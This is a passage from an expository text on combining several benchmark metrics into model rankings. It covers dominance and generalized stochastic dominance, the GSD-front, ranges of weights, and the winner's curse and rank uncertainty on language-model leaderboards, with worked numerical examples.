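All of these rules also give extra weight to near-copies of a metric, as the Epoch index does to near-copies of a benchmark. Testers who shorten a list of metrics to save money can roughly preserve the original weighting. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025) propose choosing a subset in which, for every model and every *r*, the share of metrics that place the model in the top *r* is within a small *ε* of the share in the full list. A model's mean win rate is the average of these shares over every *r* from 1 to one less than the number of models, so it also changes by at most *ε*. The number of metrics needed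 grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, however long the original list is. But the subset also preserves any imbalance in the original list, so if accuracy had four votes out of six, it will have about the same share in the subset.

Testers can recover some of the lost information without setting a full exchange rate by stating how large a lead must be to count. A buyer who can't say how much accuracy a second is worth may still know that a tenth of a second doesn't matter. In the formal logic table, GPT-3.5 Turbo is 25 points less accurate than GPT-4 Turbo and beats it only because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter. If differences under 0.1 seconds and half a byte count as ties, GPT-4 Turbo beats both of the other models and the cycle disappears. These margins are also judgements, and they can create cycles in other tables.

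## Model rankings that hold under every permitted rescaling

Weighted averages require exchange rates between metrics, and voting rules ignore how far one model leads another. A more cautious tester can report a partial ranking, which orders two models only when their comparison comes out the same under every rescaling each metric permits.

### Leading on every metric

Model A dominates model B if A scores at least as high on every metric and higher on at least one. An increasing rescaling never changes which model leads on a metric, so dominance requires only ordinal scales, and the metrics don't need a common unit. Claude Opus 4.6 dominated Claude Sonnet 4.6 on FinTrace.

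If A leads on one metric and B on another, rescaling can put either of them ahead on average, so we can't tell from order alone which is better. This doesn't make them equally good, because then any model better than A would also be better than B. Suppose A scores 70 and 40, and B scores 50 and 60. A model that scores 71 and 41 is better than A but still can't be ranked against B.

Adding a metric can make a ranked pair of models unrankable, but not the reverse. If *m* metrics were unrelated and had no ties, one of two models would lead on all of them with probability 2^(1−*m*), which is 50% for two metrics, 25% for three and 3% for six.

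Scores on real benchmarks are correlated, so dominance orders more pairs than this. Sha and Zhao (2026) found in *BenchScope* that the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard varied roughly as if there were only two independent ones. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlated at 0.96. An average counts such near-copies twice, whereas adding an exact copy of a metric doesn't change which models dominate others.

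### Comparing a few differences

Some knowledge of distances can order models that dominance can't. Suppose two tasks count equally and a given score is worth the same on both. Model X scores 0.2 on the first task and 0.8 on the second, while model Y scores 0.4 and 0.5. If *u* is the worth of a score, X's total worth minus Y's is

[*u*(0.8) − *u*(0.5)] − [*u*(0.4) − *u*(0.2)].

If we know only that higher scores are worth more, either model could be ahead. Suppose X scores 0.2 and 0.8, and Y scores 0.4 and 0.5. If scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 are worth 0, 1, 2 and 10, X leads 10 to 3. If they are worth 0, 8, 9 and 10, Y leads 17 to 10.

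Now suppose users tell us that the step from 0.5 to 0.8 is at least as large as the step from 0.2 to 0.4. Then X's total can't be lower than Y's, and it is higher unless the two steps are equal. We don't need to know how much larger the first step is, or anything about the step from 0.4 to 0.5. If we treated the scores as an interval scale, X would also come out ahead, with a mean of 0.5 against 0.45, but we would be assuming far more than we need for this conclusion.

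### Preference systems

Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, developed this reasoning into a general method. They compare classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, on many data sets and several metrics. Each classifier gets one list of scores per data set, with one score for each metric. A preference system consists of the possible lists and two relations:

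- The first relation compares lists. List *q* is at least as good as list *p* if it is at least as high on every metric.
- The second relation compares improvements. Going from *p* to *q* is at least as large an improvement as going from *r* to *s* if the gain is at least as large on every metric whose differences are meaningful.

A utility function gives each list a number, and it is compatible with the preference system if it respects both relations. One classifier dominates another under generalized stochastic dominance if its average utility over the data sets is at least as high for every compatible utility function. With a single ordinal metric, this is the same dominance that applies to averages of grades.

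At the other extreme, suppose differences are meaningful on every metric and all combinations of scores are possible. Equal gains on a metric must then add equal utility regardless of the starting score, and the only utility functions with this property are weighted sums with positive weights. One classifier therefore dominates another exactly when its mean is at least as high on every metric. In practice, researchers apply the two relations only to lists that occur in their data. This restriction leaves more utility functions to consider and makes dominance harder to establish.

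The method assumes that a given score is worth the same on every data set. If it isn't, Jansen and colleagues expect users to make the scores comparable before applying the method. A third model can't affect whether one model dominates another, which they present as an advantage over rank-based rules.

Adding a model can't change how two others are ordered if the utility functions cover all possible scores. If they cover only the observed scores, a new model can create an order between the two, but it can't reverse one. Suppose A scores 0, 0 and 1 on three tasks and B scores 0.3 on each. Let 0 be worth 0 and 1 be worth 1. From the observed gaps, we know only that 0.3 is worth less than half, so B's total could be nearly 1.5, against 1 for A. If a third model scores 0.6, the steps from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 0.6 must be worth the same, and the step from 0.6 to 1 must be worth more. A score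 of 0.3 is then worth less than a third, so B's total is below 1 and A dominates B.

### The linear program and the threshold δ

A linear program can find the utility function least favourable to a given model, which avoids checking infinitely many functions. For X and Y, let scores of 0.2 and 0.8 have utilities 0 and 1, and let scores of 0.4 and 0.5 have unknown utilities *a* and *b*. X's lead in average utility is then (1 − *a* − *b*)/2. If we know only the order, so that 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *b* ≤ 1, the lead can be as low as −0.5, and X doesn't dominate. If we also require 1 − *b* ≥ *a*, the minimum rises to 0, so X dominates.

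A real problem has one unknown for each list of scores and one condition for each comparison. In the worst case, the number of conditions grows as the fourth power of the number of lists, so doubling the number of lists can multiply the conditions by 16.

The method also has a threshold, *δ*. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, a strictly better list must be worth at least *δ* more than a worse one, and a strictly larger improvement must add at least *δ* more than a smaller one. If *δ* is 0.1 and users judge the step from 0.5 to 0.8 to be strictly larger than the step from 0.2 to 0.4, X's minimum lead rises from 0 to 0.05. A higher threshold excludes utility functions that give some differences almost no weight, so the method can rank more pairs.

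But *δ* is an assumption about what scores are worth, and a high *δ* can be a strong assumption. If we know only the order of the four scores in the example, *δ* can be at most 1/3. Setting it to 1/3 forces the scores' values to be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, however far apart the scores themselves are, and X and Y tie. Ferrante and colleagues imposed the same equal spacing on search metrics.

Jansen and colleagues use a permutation test to allow for chance. They pool two classifiers' lists of scores, divide them at random into two equal groups, and run the linear program again. After many repetitions, they check whether the real minimum lead is higher than at least 95% of the reshuffled ones. When *δ* is 0, the minimum can't exceed 0, so the test can't distinguish narrow dominance from overwhelming dominance. Even a *δ* of 0.00001 removes this limit.

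When classifier A is tested against classifier B, the null hypothesis is that B dominates A, with identical performance as the borderline case. A significant result is therefore evidence that B doesn't dominate A, which is weaker than showing that A dominates B.

### Tests on simulated and real classifiers

The researchers first simulated seven classifiers scored on two metrics, where 10 of the 21 pairs of classifiers had a true order. They varied the size of the true differences and used between 7 and 18 data sets. When used only to describe the sample, their method recovered the true order about as well as comparing average ranks on each metric. In every setting, its significance tests did at least as well as a rule requiring a significant lead on both metrics, and the small positive *δ* improved them further.

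They then compared eight real classifiers on 16 data sets using three standard measures of predictive quality. Their results show how much the second relation contributes.

| Information used | Ordered pairs, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Order of scores only | 2 |
| Order and differences, *δ* = 0 | 21 |
| Order and differences, *δ* = 0.0077 (the maximum) | 26 |

Gradient-boosted trees dominated all seven other classifiers when the comparison used differences as well as order, even with *δ* at 0. When it used order alone, they dominated only the weakest method, a single decision tree.

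Far fewer of these results were statistically significant. With *δ* at 0, no pair remained significant after correction for the number of tests. With *δ* at 0.00001, Jansen and colleagues count eleven significant pairs, seven of which are wins over the single decision tree. All eleven *p*-values are 0.003 or less, but a Bonferroni correction for all 56 directed comparisons would require them to be below 0.0009. Only four meet that threshold, all of them wins over the single tree.

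### The GSD-front

Someone choosing a classifier may not need the whole ranking. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) defines the GSD-front as the set of classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates in the generalized sense. This set is never larger than the Pareto front, which excludes a classifier only if a single competitor is better on every data set.

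One of their examples shows why it can be smaller. Each entry gives a classifier's accuracy and how quickly it trains.

| Data set | Classifier V | Classifier W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

Neither classifier is better on every data set, so both are on the Pareto front. But their fast results are the same, 0.91 and 0.85, and their slow results are 0.99 and 0.75 for W and 0.96 and 0.75 for V. If the data sets are equally likely, W therefore has the higher average under every compatible utility function, and only W is on the GSD-front.

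The 2024 paper also handles metrics of different types. One improvement counts as at least as large as another if its gain is at least as large on each metric whose differences are meaningful, and its range on each ordinal metric covers the other's. For example, gaining 20 points while rising from grade 2 to grade 4 is at least as large an improvement as gaining 15 points while rising from grade 3 to grade 4. The rule doesn't compare a rise from grade 2 to grade 4 with a rise from grade 4 to grade 5.

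The researchers applied this to seven classifiers on 80 data sets. They treated differences in accuracy as meaningful but sorted training and prediction times into ordinal levels, because times depend heavily on the computer. All seven classifiers were on the Pareto front, and three were on the GSD-front. But only 4 of the 21 pairs could be ranked, and in all four the better classifier was the single decision tree, which is fast. The Pareto front is larger partly because its definition is strict, since few classifiers beat another on all 80 data sets.

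They also tested a support vector machine against the other six classifiers. The tests ruled out dominance by four of those classifiers at the 5% level, after correction for the six tests. This result would have held even if up to 7 of the 80 data sets had come from an arbitrary source.

### Human and machine text

A decoding strategy is a rule for choosing the next word from the probabilities a language model gives to each possible word. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, asked whether any of five decoding strategies had made human writing redundant. For each of 50 prompts from Wikipedia and Wikinews, they collected one human continuation and five by the model Qwen 2.5-7B, one per strategy. Two of the researchers graded the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing their source, and a program calculated a score called Q\*Text.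 The analysis used only the order of the grades but treated the size of differences in Q\*Text as meaningful.

All five tests were significant at the 5% level, so the researchers concluded that human text belongs on the GSD-front. This shows only that no strategy dominated human text, not that human text was better than the machine text. The tests also didn't compare the five strategies with one another. The conclusion is fragile because it would hold only if at most one prompt came from an arbitrary source.

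Q\*Text already combines coherence, diversity and predictability in a formula that sets how much a gain in one offsets a loss in another, even though the researchers describe their method as avoiding arbitrary weights. Entering the three as separate metrics would have avoided this, but it would probably have left more pairs unordered.

Partial rankings can also show which tests are unusual. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) compared three methods for training neural networks on eight problems, using speed and final performance. It ranked one method above another on a problem only if it was better on one criterion and no worse on the other. It then calculated how typical each of the eight partial rankings was of the whole set. The least typical came from training an older kind of network on *War and Peace*, where the most basic method beat its two refinements. Averaging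 over the problems would have hidden this disagreement.

### Uncertain weights

A buyer who can't state exact weights may still know a range for them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) uses the term "weight family" for the set of weightings that users may request. We can ask whether model A has a higher weighted mean than model B under every weighting in the family.

The gap between two models' weighted mean scores is linear in the weights, so checking the extreme weightings is enough. If the weight on the first of two metrics can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and model A beats model B at both 0.4 and 0.6, then A beats B at every weight in between. If every weighting is allowed, each extreme weighting puts all the weight on one metric, so A must beat B on every metric.

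Suppose model K has pass rates of 90% and 40% on two benchmarks, L has 70% and 70%, M has 50% and 80%, and N has 60% and 50%. The table gives their order for every possible weight on the first benchmark.

| Weight on first benchmark | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | M, L, N, K |
| 0.25 to 0.33 | M, L, K, N |
| 0.33 to 0.5 | L, M, K, N |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | L, K, M, N |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | K, L, M, N |
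| 0.75 to 1 | K, L, N, M |

Of the six pairs of models, only L and N keep the same order throughout, with L ahead. The ranks each model can reach are more informative. K and M can each come anywhere from first to last, but L is never below second and N is never above third. If a buyer's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, L is always first and N always last.

*LivingArena* (2026) has language models question one another and reports the top five models at five weightings of questioning and answering. GPT-5.5 comes first both when only answering counts and when only questioning counts, so it must come first at every weighting in between. Its first place also doesn't depend on how the researchers normalized the two measures, because changing a measure's unit has the same effect as changing its weight. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, by contrast, is second when only answering counts and fifth at the other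 four weightings.

Checking a few weightings can miss rank changes between them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview ranks fourth at all five weightings checked. But as the weight on questioning rises from 0 to 0.25, it overtakes one model and falls behind another, so it ranks third or fifth somewhere in between unless both changes happen at exactly the same weight.

Other tests of this kind have also found that some parts of a ranking are much more stable than others. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how far language models change their writing style when prompted, and combines the measurements using four constants chosen by judgement. The same four models ranked at the top and the same two at the bottom under every rule tested, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. The test covered only a list of alternative rules, not every possible one.

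Sha and Zhao drew random weights for the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the top-ranked model changed 38% of the time. The model that leads under equal weights is 441st of 4,576 on the mathematics benchmark, so its rank can range from 1 to at least 441 depending on the weights.

Sha and Zhao also show that no weighting can reconcile conflicting metrics. If two benchmarks have a correlation of *ρ*, no combined score can have a correlation above √((1 + *ρ*)/2) with both. In one subset of 188 models, the mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark had a correlation of −0.64, so the limit is 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about 0.5 and the limit is 0.87. The choice of weights therefore matters more when the models being ranked are similar in size and overall strength.

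Country rankings can be just as sensitive. *Composite environmental indices* (Stevens et al., 2023) cites a study of the Environmental Performance Index in which changing the weights moved 67 countries by at least 30 places.

### Robust rankings that are due to luck

A ranking can hold under every rescaling and every weighting and still be due to chance. Suppose two equally good models take two unrelated tests. Ignoring ties, one of them will lead on both tests half the time, and so dominate the other. Conversely, a million graded answers would leave almost no sampling error, but the order of two models' average grades could still depend on which numbers are assigned to the grades.

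Sampling error also makes the top score on a leaderboard too high on average, because the winner was probably lucky. Suppose ten models each have a true pass rate of 78% and take a test of 500 tasks. If their errors were independent, the best observed score would average nearly 81%. Real models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which reduces the effect.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this "winner's curse" on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of tasks, ranked the models again, and compared the winner's score in the sample with its score on the full benchmark. The average amount by which the sample score is higher, adjusted for the smaller sample, estimates how inflated the top score is.

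On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. The estimated inflation in the top score was 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. In the repeated samples, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third model came first 26.4% of the time. Each leader's 80% interval ran from first to sixth place, and the researchers put 13 models in the top tier.

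The correction was checked by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Twelve of the benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier.

Rank intervals depend only on the order of the models' scores in each sample, so replacing pass rates with odds would leave them unchanged. What the tester treats as a random sample does affect them, as Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) showed for 15 models on MMLU in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*. They tested every pair of models for a significant difference. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst possible rank is 15 minus the number significantly worse.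 For example, a model significantly worse than two others and significantly better than nine could rank anywhere from third to sixth.

Each model answered 100 questions in each of 57 subjects, under each of 100 prompt wordings. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated each model's 570,000 answers as independent, every model had a single rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, many intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The second analysis is the relevant one for predicting how the models would rank on new subjects. Treating the prompt wordings as the sample gave results much like the first analysis, so the choice of subjects matters more here than the choice of wording.

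With so many answers, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether one model leads by more than a stated margin, such as two percentage points. Such a margin makes the choice of scale relevant again, because the same gap in percentage points can correspond to very different gaps in odds.

### Choosing one model

An obvious objection to partial rankings is that they can leave a shortlist of three or thirteen models for a buyer who usually has to choose one. A single score settles the choice and is easier to publish and explain.

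Choosing the best model doesn't require a complete ranking. The buyer with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 can choose L without deciding between K and M. Someone comparing the models in LivingArena can choose GPT-5.5 without a view on how questioning compares with answering. If several candidates remain after the buyer excludes every dominated model, the buyer can consider price or narrow the range of weights.

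When the best model depends on the weights, a buyer who chooses by a single published score is using the publisher's weights instead of their own. A publisher who wants to offer a default can report the score under equal weights alongside the range of ranks each model can reach as the weights vary. A buyer with no further information can then follow the default and see how much the ranking depends on the weights.

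The objection is stronger when a partial ranking leaves models unordered because of utility functions that nobody has. The comparison of eight classifiers ranked only 2 of 28 pairs when it used order alone, partly because it allowed for users to whom nearly all differences in accuracy are worthless. Kaiser and Vendrik made a similar complaint about extreme rescalings of happiness. The remedy is to find out which differences users consider larger. In the example of X and Y, one such judgement was enough to decide between the models.
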